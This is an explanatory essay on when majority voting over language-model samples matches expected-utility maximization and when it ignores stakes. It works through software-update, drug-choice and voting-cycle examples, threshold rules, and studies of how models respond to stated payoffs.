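If utility is all-or-nothing, the vote maximizes expected utility as long as the vote shares rank the answers correctly by probability. When GPT-4.1's winner had at least 80% of the votes, it was right only 52% of the time, but always choosing some other option on those questions could have been right at most 48% of the time. A developer can use questions with known answers to correct the shares, for instance by treating a share of 90% as a probability of 55%. If larger shares always map to larger probabilities, this correction never changes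 the winner. The correction matters when a program weighs probabilities against possible losses, because the result depends on the size of the probabilities.

### Votes from separate sites

The derivation treats the shares as credences from the start. Another approach treats each vote as evidence and computes the credences with Bayes' rule. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney, 2026) does this for a group of sites, such as laboratories or clinics, that must agree on one experiment. Each site recommends an experiment based on its own partial information. The best experiment is the one a planner with all the information would choose.

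They prove that the majority vote is the best rule under four assumptions. All wrong choices are equally bad, and all $L$ experiments are equally likely to be the best one beforehand. Every site recommends the best experiment with the same probability $\alpha$ and each of the others with the same smaller probability $\beta$. The recommendations are also independent once it is known which experiment is best. If $N_j$ of $M$ sites recommend experiment $j$, the probability that $j$ is best is then proportional to

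$$\alpha^{N_j}\beta^{M-N_j} = \beta^M \left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{N_j}$$

Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, this rises with every additional vote, so the experiment with the most votes is the most probable one.

The counterexample keeps every assumption except equal reliability. Two barely informative sites each recommend the best of three experiments with probability 0.36 and each of the others with probability 0.32. A third site recommends the best one with probability 0.90 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The first two sites recommend experiment 1, and the third recommends experiment 2.

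| Best experiment | Probability of these three recommendations | Probability that it is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.00648 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.09216 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.00512 | 5% |

The majority chooses experiment 1, although experiment 2 is far more likely to be the best. This failure isn't caused by unequal costs. Nagananda and colleagues study unequal costs in separate simulations, where choosing the most probable experiment gave the highest accuracy but also the greatest average loss of information.

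The counterexample applies to panels of different models, some of which may be much more reliable than others, but not to repeated samples from one model at fixed settings, which are all equally reliable. This may partly explain why weighting such samples by confidence has gained so little.

Even equally reliable voters can make one kind of error more often than another. Suppose three models review code samples, half of which contain a bug. Each model approves sound code 90% of the time and buggy code 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that two particular models approve and the third rejects is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for sound code and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for buggy code. Code approved by two of the three models therefore has a 54% chance of containing a bug, even though the majority approved it. A rejection is stronger evidence than an approval here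 because these models rarely reject sound code.

Repeated samples from one model also violate the independence assumption, because they share errors. But the vote can still be the best rule, since the proof's assumptions are sufficient for that and not all of them are necessary. In the earlier example, where confidence in a majority never rose above 0.75, the majority's answer was still the better choice.

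### Does almost any rule maximize some utility?

A skeptic could say that this match between the vote and expected utility shows very little. A program that always returns the alphabetically first answer also maximizes expected utility, if returning that answer has a utility of 1 and returning any other has a utility of 0. The general formula for minimum Bayes risk accepts any gain function, and the mean and the median each maximize the expected value of some gain function too.

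The objection is right that the existence of a matching utility function proves nothing. The alphabetical program's utility function depends only on what the program does, so it would fit no matter how bad its answers were. All-or-nothing utility depends on whether the answer is right, and teachers and benchmark designers often score answers this way for reasons unrelated to voting. When a question is scored this way, the derivation gives a reason to vote, and it would not justify returning the mean.

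A utility function should also describe what people value. Bertsch and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which the program's utility function was an automatic quality score, and the settings that maximized it were not the ones people preferred.

Expected utility theory also requires choices to respond to changes in what the outcomes are worth. The vote responds when the answer distribution changes, but not when one kind of error becomes a hundred times more harmful. One could still describe the vote as maximizing all-or-nothing utility, but only by ignoring how much worse the developer now considers that error.

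The match between voting and expected utility maximization is most useful for checking a program's assumptions. If a shop's program uses a vote to choose how many units to order, it treats an order one unit short as no better than one a thousand units short. A developer who finds that absurd can return the median of the same samples instead.

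## Why does the vote ignore stakes, and when does that change the choice?

The vote ignores stakes because every sample counts once, no matter how much depends on the decision. With two options, this leads to a worse choice when the winning action risks the costlier mistake and its lead is too small to justify the risk. With three or more options, the best one may get no votes.

### A vote on shipping an update

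Suppose a program asks a model 100 times whether to ship a software update. In 70 samples the model concludes that the update is safe and recommends shipping it. In the other 30 it concludes that the update is faulty and recommends holding it back. Shipping a safe update gains 10, shipping a faulty one loses 100, and holding gives 0 in either case. If the program treats the shares as credences, the expected utility of shipping is

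$$EU(\text{ship}) = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-100) = -23$$

Holding has an expected utility of 0, so it is the better choice. But shipping wins the vote 70 to 30, and more samples would only make that result more certain.

Shipping is worthwhile only if the credence $p$ that the update is safe is high enough:

$$10p - 100(1-p) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{100}{110} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

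If an action gains $G$ when it is right and loses $L$ when it is wrong, and the alternative gives 0, the two options have equal expected value when the probability that the action is right is $L/(G+L)$. This probability is the break-even credence. If shipping loses ten times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, votes for shipping would have to outnumber votes against it by ten to one. Majority voting puts the cutoff at one half, which is correct only if the gain and the loss are equal.

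Only the loss from a faulty update changes from row to row in the table. The last column gives the number of votes, out of 100, at which shipping becomes at least as good as holding.

| Loss if faulty | Break-even credence | Expected utility of shipping with 70 votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 4 | 50 |
| 20 | 67% | 1 | 67 |
| 30 | 75% | −2 | 75 |
| 100 | 91% | −23 | 91 |
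| 1,000 | 99% | −293 | 100 |

With 70 votes for shipping, the majority's choice is right as long as the loss from a faulty update is below about 23. Majority voting can also be too cautious. If that loss were only 1 and 30 samples recommended shipping, the majority would be against shipping, although shipping would have an expected utility of 2.3.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives the same condition for programs that classify cases by majority vote. The majority's label always minimizes the expected loss if it risks the less harmful of the two possible errors. If it risks the more harmful one, whether it minimizes the expected loss depends on how much more harmful that error is and on the margin of the vote.

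All of these figures treat an answer's vote share as the probability that it is correct, but the vote share is often higher than that probability. If a model were as overconfident about updates as GPT-4.1 was in Ding's data, even 95 votes for shipping would not be enough to justify it.

### An option that is never the best

In the update example, the better action got 30 votes. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes a decision in which the better action might get none. A doctor, Susan, has a patient who is equally likely to have condition A or condition C, and she cannot find out which. Drug A cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either condition. Frank Jackson published the original version of this case in 1991.

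MacAskill and Ord give no numbers, but suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, an almost complete cure 90 and death 0.

| Drug | Condition A (credence 0.5) | Condition C (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan should give drug B. She can be certain it isn't the best drug for her patient's condition, but each of the others carries a 50% risk of killing him. MacAskill and Ord say giving drug C would be reckless even if the patient turned out to have condition C.

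Suppose a program asks a model which drug to give, and each sample diagnoses the patient and then names the drug that cures that condition. About half the samples name drug A and half name drug C. Drug B gets no votes, however many samples the program draws, and the patient dies about half the time.

Agents often have to choose between acting on a guess and taking a precaution first. Suppose an agent has to edit a server's settings but doesn't know which of two files the server uses, and editing the wrong one would break another service. The sensible choice is to back up both files first. But an agent that knew which file the server used would skip the backup to save time, so if each sample guesses the file and acts as though the guess were correct, none will propose a backup. Running a test or asking the user can lose votes for the same reason.

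MacAskill and Ord write mainly about moral uncertainty, and one of their examples is closer to the software update. Someone has 51% credence in a moral theory under which an action is permissible and 49% in one under which it is gravely wrong. The alternative is only slightly wrong under the first theory and permissible under the second. They argue that the alternative is the appropriate choice because the decision should depend on the stakes under each theory as well as how likely each theory is. This counts against My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible.

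### Samples that weigh the stakes themselves

A defender of voting could reply that the tally will reflect the stakes if each sample takes them into account. If the prompt states that a faulty update loses 100, samples can recommend holding an update even if they rate it as probably safe. If the prompt asks which drug Susan should give, instead of which drug would cure the patient, samples can recommend drug B.

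This reply is correct, and it is a good reason to state the payoffs in the prompt. But counting votes still discards how strongly each sample's reasoning favors its recommendation. For example, 100 samples could all be given the update's payoffs and calculate expected utility correctly, but reach different credences that the update is safe.

| Samples | Credence that the update is safe | Expected utility of shipping | Recommendation |
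|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 4.5 | Ship |
| 40 | 0.30 | −67 | Hold |

Shipping wins by 60 votes to 40. But the average expected utility of shipping is 0.6 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 67 = −24.1, because the expected loss in the 40 samples against shipping is much larger than the expected gain in the 60 samples for it. Averaging the credences first gives the same result. The average is 0.69, well below the 0.91 needed to ship.

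In this setting, each sample recommends shipping if its credence is at least 10/11, the break-even point. With an odd number of samples, a majority therefore recommends shipping exactly when the median credence is at least 10/11, but expected utility depends on the mean. The median and mean can fall on different sides of 10/11 when the credences are skewed, for example because most samples detect no fault and a minority detect a serious one.

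Samples from one model do vary in this way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times and then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning.

One advantage of ignoring the strength of a recommendation is that a single bad sample can't do much damage. Suppose 99 samples predict a gain of 10 and one predicts a loss of 10,000. The average is −90.1, so a program that averaged them would hold the update. If the predicted loss had no basis, holding the update would be a mistake, and the vote would avoid it. A developer can get much of the same protection by setting the payoffs in code and taking only probabilities from the samples. One sample out of 100 can then shift the average probability by at most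 one percentage point.

### Multiplying one payoff

One way to test whether a program responds to stakes is to multiply a single payoff, keep everything else the same, and see whether its choice changes. With a credence of 0.7 and a gain of 10, a program that maximizes expected utility will switch from shipping to holding when the loss rises past about 23. The code that counts votes cannot respond, because it never receives the payoffs. Majority voting can therefore respond to stakes only if the model changes its answers when the prompt states different stakes.

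Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, letting models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points and abstaining earned 0, so a model should answer only if its credence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 10, the break-even credence is 10/11, the same as for the software update.

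Varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed the models' behavior. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they still answered nearly everything. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on that test averaged 67%, but its decision whether to answer matched what its confidence implied only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

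The failure was more in the decision than in the stated confidence. Confidence correctly stayed the same when the penalty changed, since a harsher penalty is not evidence about the answer. When ordinary code compared the stated confidence with the break-even value, GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Because the model was overconfident, this was still worse than the score of 0 it would have received for abstaining on every question.

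Newer models may do better. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts stated that missing a case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A model that minimizes expected loss should then start to act when its credence reaches 33%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. Smolin and Wilder inferred each model's credence from its answers to other prompts and estimated the credence at which it began to act.

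GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models plotted, had cutoffs closer to the correct values than those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also changed their cutoffs when a prompt presented the same payoffs as a bet, often requiring a higher credence to act. This framing had little effect on the strongest model.

The two studies differ in the choices they offered as well as in the age of the models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues let models abstain, and suggest that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. Smolin and Wilder asked models to choose between two actions, neither of which meant declining the task. A model could therefore respond well to stakes when deciding whether to screen a patient but still answer exam questions when it should abstain.

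Reasoning before answering also seems to matter. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) raises one player's prize in matching pennies, a game that one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the model Gemma 4 reasoned first, it chose the action with the larger prize in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt. When models had to answer immediately, Gemma 4 still shifted toward that action, but Qwen3.8 and Nemotron showed no clear response. The best move also depends on what the opponent will do, so the results show sensitivity to the prize but not whether the models weighed it correctly.

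A good test also needs a control that multiplies every payoff by the same positive number. Like a change of currency, this never affects which action has the highest expected utility. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) scaled payoffs this way in games between agents and found that the rate of cooperation shifted by up to 64 percentage points (for Grok). The five models it tested often moved in opposite directions. A model whose choice changes when one payoff rises may therefore be reacting to the size of the numbers in the prompt, without weighing gains against losses.

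### Threshold rules

Economists have long been able to make a vote depend on stakes by changing the number of votes an action needs. Under a threshold rule, a committee takes an action only if at least $k$ of its $n$ members approve. Simple majority and unanimity are both threshold rules. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best $k$ for a committee that accepts or rejects projects.

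Applied to software updates, their model works as follows. A share $\alpha$ of updates is safe. Each reviewer approves a safe update with probability $s$ and a faulty one with a smaller probability $f$, and the reviewers' errors are independent. Shipping gains $G$ if the update is safe and loses $L$ if it is faulty. When exactly $k$ reviewers approve, shipping has a non-negative expected utility if

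$$\left(\frac{s}{f}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-s}{1-f}\right)^{n-k} \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)L}{\alpha G}$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly the votes indicate a safe update. The right-hand side, which Sah and Stiglitz call $\beta$, combines the stakes with how common faulty updates are. The best threshold is the smallest $k$ that satisfies the condition. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is optimal if $\beta = 1$ and reviewers are as likely to reject a safe update as to approve a faulty one.

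Suppose half of all updates are safe and nine reviewers each judge correctly 80% of the time. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, $\beta$ is 10. The left-hand side simplifies to $4^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of approvals minus the number of rejections. A 5 to 4 vote gives 4, which is below $\beta$, and a 6 to 3 vote gives 64, which is above it, so the program should require six approvals.

| Approvals required | Safe updates shipped | Faulty updates shipped | Expected utility per update |
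|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 98.0% | 1.96% | 3.92 |
| 6 | 91.4% | 0.31% | 4.42 |
| 7 | 73.8% | 0.03% | 3.68 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 13.4% | below 0.001% | 0.67 |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates faulty updates, but it is much worse than a majority because it also blocks most of the safe ones.

Six out of nine is a far lower threshold than the 91 out of 100 in the first example because the reviewers are independent, so each one adds evidence about the update. After a 6 to 3 vote, the probability that the update is safe is 64/65, or 98%, although only two thirds of the reviewers approved. With 99 such reviewers, the best threshold would be 51, one more than a simple majority. Sah and Stiglitz similarly find that when the two error rates are equal, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. This reasoning doesn't apply to repeated samples from one model,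 because they share errors. A 51 to 48 split among them mostly shows that the model is about equally likely to give either answer.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the best rule for choices between two options in a more general setting. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, explain how it works when some members are more reliable than others. The committee gives each member a weight and acts if the total weight in favor reaches a cutoff. In the notation above, a member's weight is

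$$w = \log\left(\frac{s}{f} \cdot \frac{1-f}{1-s}\right)$$

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets about 1.6 times the weight of one who is right 80% of the time. The weights don't depend on the payoffs, so if a faulty update becomes more harmful, only the cutoff rises. Repeated samples from one model are equally reliable, so they get equal weights, and the cutoff is the only thing left to choose.

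Unequal error rates can justify a different threshold even when both mistakes are equally harmful. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid, and they often failed to reject invalid ones. Across six generators whose outputs people had also checked, the largest error was 14.8% with a simple majority, not much better than the worst single judge's 17.6%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8%.

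A threshold rule can even fix the doctor example if the developer makes drug B the default. With the utilities above, drug A or drug C is worth giving only if the credence in the matching condition is at least 90%. A program could give one of them when enough samples agree on the diagnosis to justify that credence, and otherwise give drug B. Drug B would not have to appear in any sample, but the developer would have to know about it.

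### How much do better thresholds help?

Li and Hai, whose measurements of shared errors were discussed earlier, ran the fullest test of threshold rules on language models. They used 174,384 votes cast by 28 models on four screening tasks, from fact checking to code review. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items, used those rates to choose a threshold for each committee, and measured the results on the other half.

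They scored each rule by its loss:

$$R = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

$\kappa$ plays the same role as Sah and Stiglitz's $\beta$. Li and Hai set $\kappa$ to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so accepting a bad item was sometimes the more serious error and sometimes the less serious. The table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100.

| Rule | Scaled loss |
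|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Cost-sensitive threshold, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| Cost-sensitive threshold, allowing for shared errors | 50.77 |

Choosing the vote threshold to account for shared errors reduced the loss by 15.7% compared with a majority vote. About four fifths of that reduction came from making the threshold cost-sensitive. Modeling the shared errors changed the threshold in 41% of cases but added only 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33).

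For comparison, a program that ignored the votes could accept everything when $\kappa$ is below 1 and reject everything otherwise. Its scaled loss would average 75. Majority voting lowers that loss by about 15 points, and the best threshold rule lowers it by about 24.

Responding to stakes accounts for only part of the improvement over a majority. The chosen thresholds also correct for models that approve too readily or too rarely, as in *Beyond Consensus*, and this can help even when $\kappa$ is 1. On the other hand, the stakes in this experiment were fairly mild. Li and Hai's maximum $\beta$ was 4, while the software update had a $\beta$ of 10 when half of all updates were safe.

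Very high stakes push the best threshold toward unanimity, but a unanimous vote is not always the strongest evidence. Li and Hai show that if models' votes are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, approval by all nine members of a committee can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by only eight. This is because models that share a mistake tend to approve a bad item unanimously, while at least one model often objects to a good item.

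Better thresholds reduced the loss by only 2.0% for committees of three samples from one model, compared with 19.9% for committees that included different models. Samples from one model nearly always agreed, so requiring one, two or three approvals usually led to the same decision.

Taking more samples would not solve this problem when the stakes are high. If a faulty update loses 1,000, the break-even credence for shipping is 99%. A model that recommends shipping in 97% of its runs will still be unanimous across 100 samples about 5% of the time, so unanimity is weak evidence that its true share is as high as 99%. Even a true share of 99% would justify shipping only if the model were right 99% of the time when it was that consistent.

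## Which theory of choice fits the vote when the options are actions?

When the options are actions, the vote most closely resembles a preference for the most probable winner, the option more likely than its rival to turn out better. The two can match exactly when there are only two options, but with three or more, the vote can choose an action that would lose to each of the others in a direct comparison.

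### Preferring the most probable winner

The formal theory of this preference comes from an economist, Blavatskyy, in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A person with this preference chooses lottery $L_1$ over lottery $L_2$ exactly when

$$\Pr(L_1 \text{ gives the better outcome}) > \Pr(L_2 \text{ gives the better outcome})$$

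The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and ignores how far apart they are. In the earlier software example, shipping the update has a 0.7 probability of turning out better than holding it, so shipping is the most probable winner whether a faulty update would lose 100 or 100 million.

Blavatskyy found in an earlier experiment that the preference appears when people follow a simple majority rule, picking the lottery that does better in most of the equally likely states. A vote works in much the same way, with samples in place of states. Each sample contains a judgment about the situation, such as that the update is safe, and the action that is best if that judgment is correct. The program then counts how many samples give each action.

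Another version of expected utility theory would not fit the vote better. Causal and evidential decision theory, for instance, differ on which probabilities an agent should use to evaluate an action, but in both, the evaluation also depends on how good or bad the outcomes are.

Blavatskyy treats the majority rule as a shortcut for a limited range of decisions, such as choices between lotteries with equal or similar expected values. When the expected values are close, ignoring the size of the outcomes loses little on average. In the update example, the expected values differ by 23, more than twice the gain from a safe update.

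### Which axioms of expected utility go

The standard axioms of expected utility theory are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that a preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

Blavatskyy proves that a person prefers the most probable winner exactly when the person's choices between pairs of lotteries satisfy five axioms.

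| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent. |
| Continuity | If $L_1$ is better than $L_2$ and $L_2$ is better than $L_3$, some random mixture of $L_1$ and $L_3$ is exactly as good as $L_2$. |
| Stochastic dominance | A lottery is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some level. |
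| Weak independence | Suppose a person is indifferent within each of two pairs of lotteries, and the probabilities differ in the same proportions in both pairs. Mixing the pairs then preserves the indifference. |
| Fanning-in | A person becomes extremely willing to take risks as the best outcome becomes nearly certain, and extremely cautious as the worst one does. |

In the published version of the paper, Blavatskyy (2006) uses a different list, consisting of solvability, convexity, symmetry and fanning-in.

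Expected utility theory satisfies the first four axioms in the table but violates fanning-in. The table leaves out transitivity and replaces independence with a weaker condition. Suppose a cautious action always gives a medium outcome, while a bold one gives the best outcome with probability 0.4 and the worst with probability 0.6. The cautious action wins by 0.6 to 0.4 because it gives the better outcome with probability 0.6.

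Now suppose each action also has a 50% chance, drawn separately, of giving the best outcome regardless. The bold action now gives the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst with probability 0.3. It wins when it gives the best outcome and the cautious action gives the medium one, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The cautious action wins only when the bold one gives the worst outcome, which has probability 0.30. The preference has reversed, although both actions improved in the same way. This reversal violates independence, but fanning-in predicts it because the best outcome has become more likely.

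### A comparison instead of a score

Expected utility theory gives each option its own score. Preferring the most probable winner requires a function of two options, which measures how well one does against the other. If $L_1$ gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and $L_2$ gives $x_j$ with probability $q_j$, the function is

$$\varphi(L_1, L_2) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, \psi(x_i, x_j)$$

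and the person chooses $L_1$ when the result is positive. Here $\psi(x_i, x_j)$ is the advantage of getting $x_i$ instead of $x_j$. Economists call $\varphi$ a skew-symmetric bilinear utility function. It is skew-symmetric because swapping the options reverses its sign, and bilinear because it is linear in the probabilities of each option.

For the most probable winner, $\psi$ is 1 if the first outcome is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if the two are equal. Expected utility is the special case in which $\psi$ is the difference in utility, $u(x_i) - u(x_j)$. The double sum then splits into the expected utility of $L_1$ minus that of $L_2$, so each option can have its own score. The sum does not split this way in general when $\psi$ takes only the values 1, −1 and 0.

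Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, uses the same formula. Its main assumption, regret aversion, is that one large disadvantage counts for more than several small ones that add up to it. If $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$, then $\psi(x,z)$ exceeds $\psi(x,y) + \psi(y,z)$. Squaring the difference between outcomes is one way to satisfy this condition. The table applies all three theories to the update, which has a 0.7 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.3 chance of losing 100.

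| Theory | Advantage of a better outcome | Shipping compared with holding |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The difference | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 |
| Regret theory | The squared difference | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10,000 = −2,930 |
| Most probable winner | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

As Blavatskyy points out, the most probable winner reverses regret aversion. The advantage of $x$ over $z$ counts as 1, while the two smaller steps between them add up to 2. A regret-averse person would therefore have even more reason than an expected utility maximizer to reject the vote's answer here.

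### Actions that share the same states

Blavatskyy assumes that the two lotteries are independent, like two separate wheels of fortune. The actions in a vote are not independent, because each sample compares them under a single view of the situation. The vote can therefore violate stochastic dominance, which is one of the five axioms. Suppose three states are equally likely and two actions have these utilities.

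| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B does better in two of the three states, so it wins a vote in which a third of the samples assume each state. But A is equally likely to give 1, 2 or 4, while B is equally likely to give 1, 2 or 3, so anyone who looked only at these probabilities would choose A. If the two outcomes were drawn independently, A would also be more likely to give the higher number, by 4/9 to 3/9.

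Sharing states can also remove a violation of independence. In the example of the cautious and bold actions, suppose a single coin toss decides whether both give the best outcome. The actions tie when they both give it, and the cautious action still wins overall, by 0.30 to 0.20. Transitivity is the axiom that a vote clearly breaks, at least when a program votes on options in pairs.

### When there are more than two options

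Suppose a shop's program asks a model what to do about a customer's broken laptop, and the samples rank the options as follows.

| Share of samples | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Refund (A) | Replace (B) | Repair (C) |
| 35% | Repair (C) | Replace (B) | Refund (A) |
| 25% | Replace (B) | Repair (C) | Refund (A) |

The vote counts only first choices, so a refund wins with 40%. But a refund is the only option that loses both of its direct comparisons, by 60% to 40% against both replacement and repair. Replacement also beats repair, by 65% to 35%.

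The vote picks the option most likely to be the best of all. Blavatskyy mentions this version of the preference too, but the axioms cover only choices between two options. Being the best of two options is the same as beating the other one, but with three options, a compromise can win every pairwise comparison even though few samples rank it first.

Now suppose the shop runs out of spare parts and can no longer repair the laptop. The samples that favored repair now count toward their second choice, and replacement wins by 60% to 40%. Removing a losing option has changed the result from a refund to a replacement. No fixed ranking allows this, because a ranking that puts a refund above both alternatives also puts it above replacement alone. An expected utility maximizer would not switch either, unless the lack of parts changed the value of a refund or a replacement. The example assumes that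 the model's rankings stay the same when the prompt lists fewer options, which may not be true.

A program could instead ask each sample for a full ranking and choose the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Here that would select replacement, but the method still ignores stakes. In the earlier example of the doctor, every pair of drugs would tie, even though the drug that almost cures either condition is by far the best choice. Also, sometimes no option beats all the others.

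### Cycles

Suppose a program chooses among three web hosts, A, B and C, and the samples are split equally among three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two thirds of the samples rank A above B, two thirds rank B above C, and two thirds rank C above A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each sample's ranking is consistent.

If the program votes on all three providers at once, they tie. But it can lose money when offers come one at a time. Suppose the website uses provider A, and C offers to take it over for a $50 fee, which is too small to change any sample's ranking. Two thirds of the samples prefer C to A, so the program pays and switches. B then makes the same offer and wins the vote, and then A does the same. The website is back with provider A, and the program has spent $150. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

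More samples make this loss more likely. If the program draws one sample per offer, it accepts all three with probability $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, or about 30%. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give the same figure for a person whose ranking changes at random between choices. With three samples per offer, the probability rises to 41%, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

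Requiring a supermajority before switching only partly prevents cycles. With three options, the weakest majority in a cycle can't exceed two thirds, so a program that required 70% would avoid them. But with four options and four equally common rankings, every step of a cycle can have 75% support. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that supermajority rules lead to the same paradoxes as majority rule, only less often.

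### My Favorite Option

Philosophers have debated a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. The rule, called My Favorite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. Moral theories correspond to samples, and the person's credence in each theory corresponds to its share of the votes. If every theory permits only its highest-ranked option, the rule is a vote weighted by credence.

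MacAskill and Ord argue against it with a money pump. Ursula has almost equal credence in three theories, which rank her options as follows.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A and may exchange it for B. Theories 2 and 3 favor B, so it has a 67% chance of being the right choice, and she accepts. She then exchanges B for C, which theories 1 and 2 favor, and C for A′, which theories 1 and 3 favor. But A′ is worse than A according to all three theories, so by following the rule at every step she has ended up with something she is certain is worse than what she had. Further rounds could leave her with worse and worse options.

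A standard reply is that Ursula should look ahead. If she doesn't know which offers are coming, her ignorance is to blame for the loss. If she does know, she can see that accepting C will lead her to A′, so her second choice is really between B and A′. She keeps B because it is more likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord accept that this works in simple cases but say Rabinowicz has shown that it fails in more complex ones.

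Looking ahead can't protect a program that votes on each offer in isolation. Either the model or the code around it must consider later offers. A developer who knows those offers can list them in the prompt, so that the model compares the final results in each sample.

Philosophers also disagree about how much money pumps prove. Two years after that paper, MacAskill and Ord defended a different voting rule for moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), written with Krister Bykvist. Their Borda rule gives each option points for the options ranked below it and subtracts points for those ranked above it. Its ranking of two options can also reverse when a third is removed. In their example, a manager has 30% credence in a theory that ranks three job applicants A over B over C, 30% in one that ranks them B over C over A, and 40% in one that ranks them C over A over B. The Borda rule picks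 C, but if A withdraws, it picks B.

An ordinary vote weighted by credence would switch in the same way. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses the worry that such reversals invite money pumps, but calls money-pump arguments "of dubious cogency", citing work by Arif Ahmed. Gustafsson disagrees and argues that looking ahead in a very limited way is enough to rebut Ahmed's defence.

A stronger defence of My Favorite Option is that stakes are hard to compare between moral theories. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism values the average. Neither theory includes a rate for converting units of total well-being into units of average well-being. If one unit of each counts equally, the average theory hardly ever affects a decision, and Gustafsson argues that any other rate looks arbitrary. Someone who can't compare the stakes can't calculate expected moral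 value across theories, but can still use a rule that needs only each theory's ranking of the options.

The same defence could apply to a vote if the samples disagree about values that are hard to compare, such as a patient's privacy and the benefits of medical research. It gives little support to voting on a software update, where the company can estimate every outcome in money.

Gustafsson nevertheless rejects the rule, for a reason that doesn't require comparing stakes between theories. The following example has the same structure as his argument but is about a broken server instead of two moral theories. The fault is equally likely to be in the database or the network. A log will soon point to one of them, and it is right 60% of the time. The agent can then repair the part the log points to, worth 5 if the log is right and 1 if it is wrong, or use a workaround worth 4 in either case.

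After reading the log, the agent has a credence of 0.6 that the repair will turn out better. My Favorite Option recommends the repair, and so does a vote in which 60% of the samples trust the log. Now suppose the fault is in fact in the database. Averaged over what the log might show, following the log is worth

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

The result is the same if the fault is in the network. Whichever part is broken, following the rule has a lower expected value than always using the workaround, which is worth 4. In Gustafsson's version, two moral theories replace the two possible faults, and the rule leads to a plan that is worse under both theories than an available alternative. Each comparison is within one theory, so the difficulty of comparing stakes between theories does not excuse this result.

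The Borda rule fails in the same case when applied only to the options currently available. Gustafsson concludes that any method that avoids comparing stakes must either choose the worse plan or let options that are no longer available influence the choice. So My Favorite Option is no worse here than its main rivals among these methods. But if the stakes can be compared, as they can for the server, an agent that maximizes expected value will avoid the problem by using the workaround.

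### When only finishing first counts

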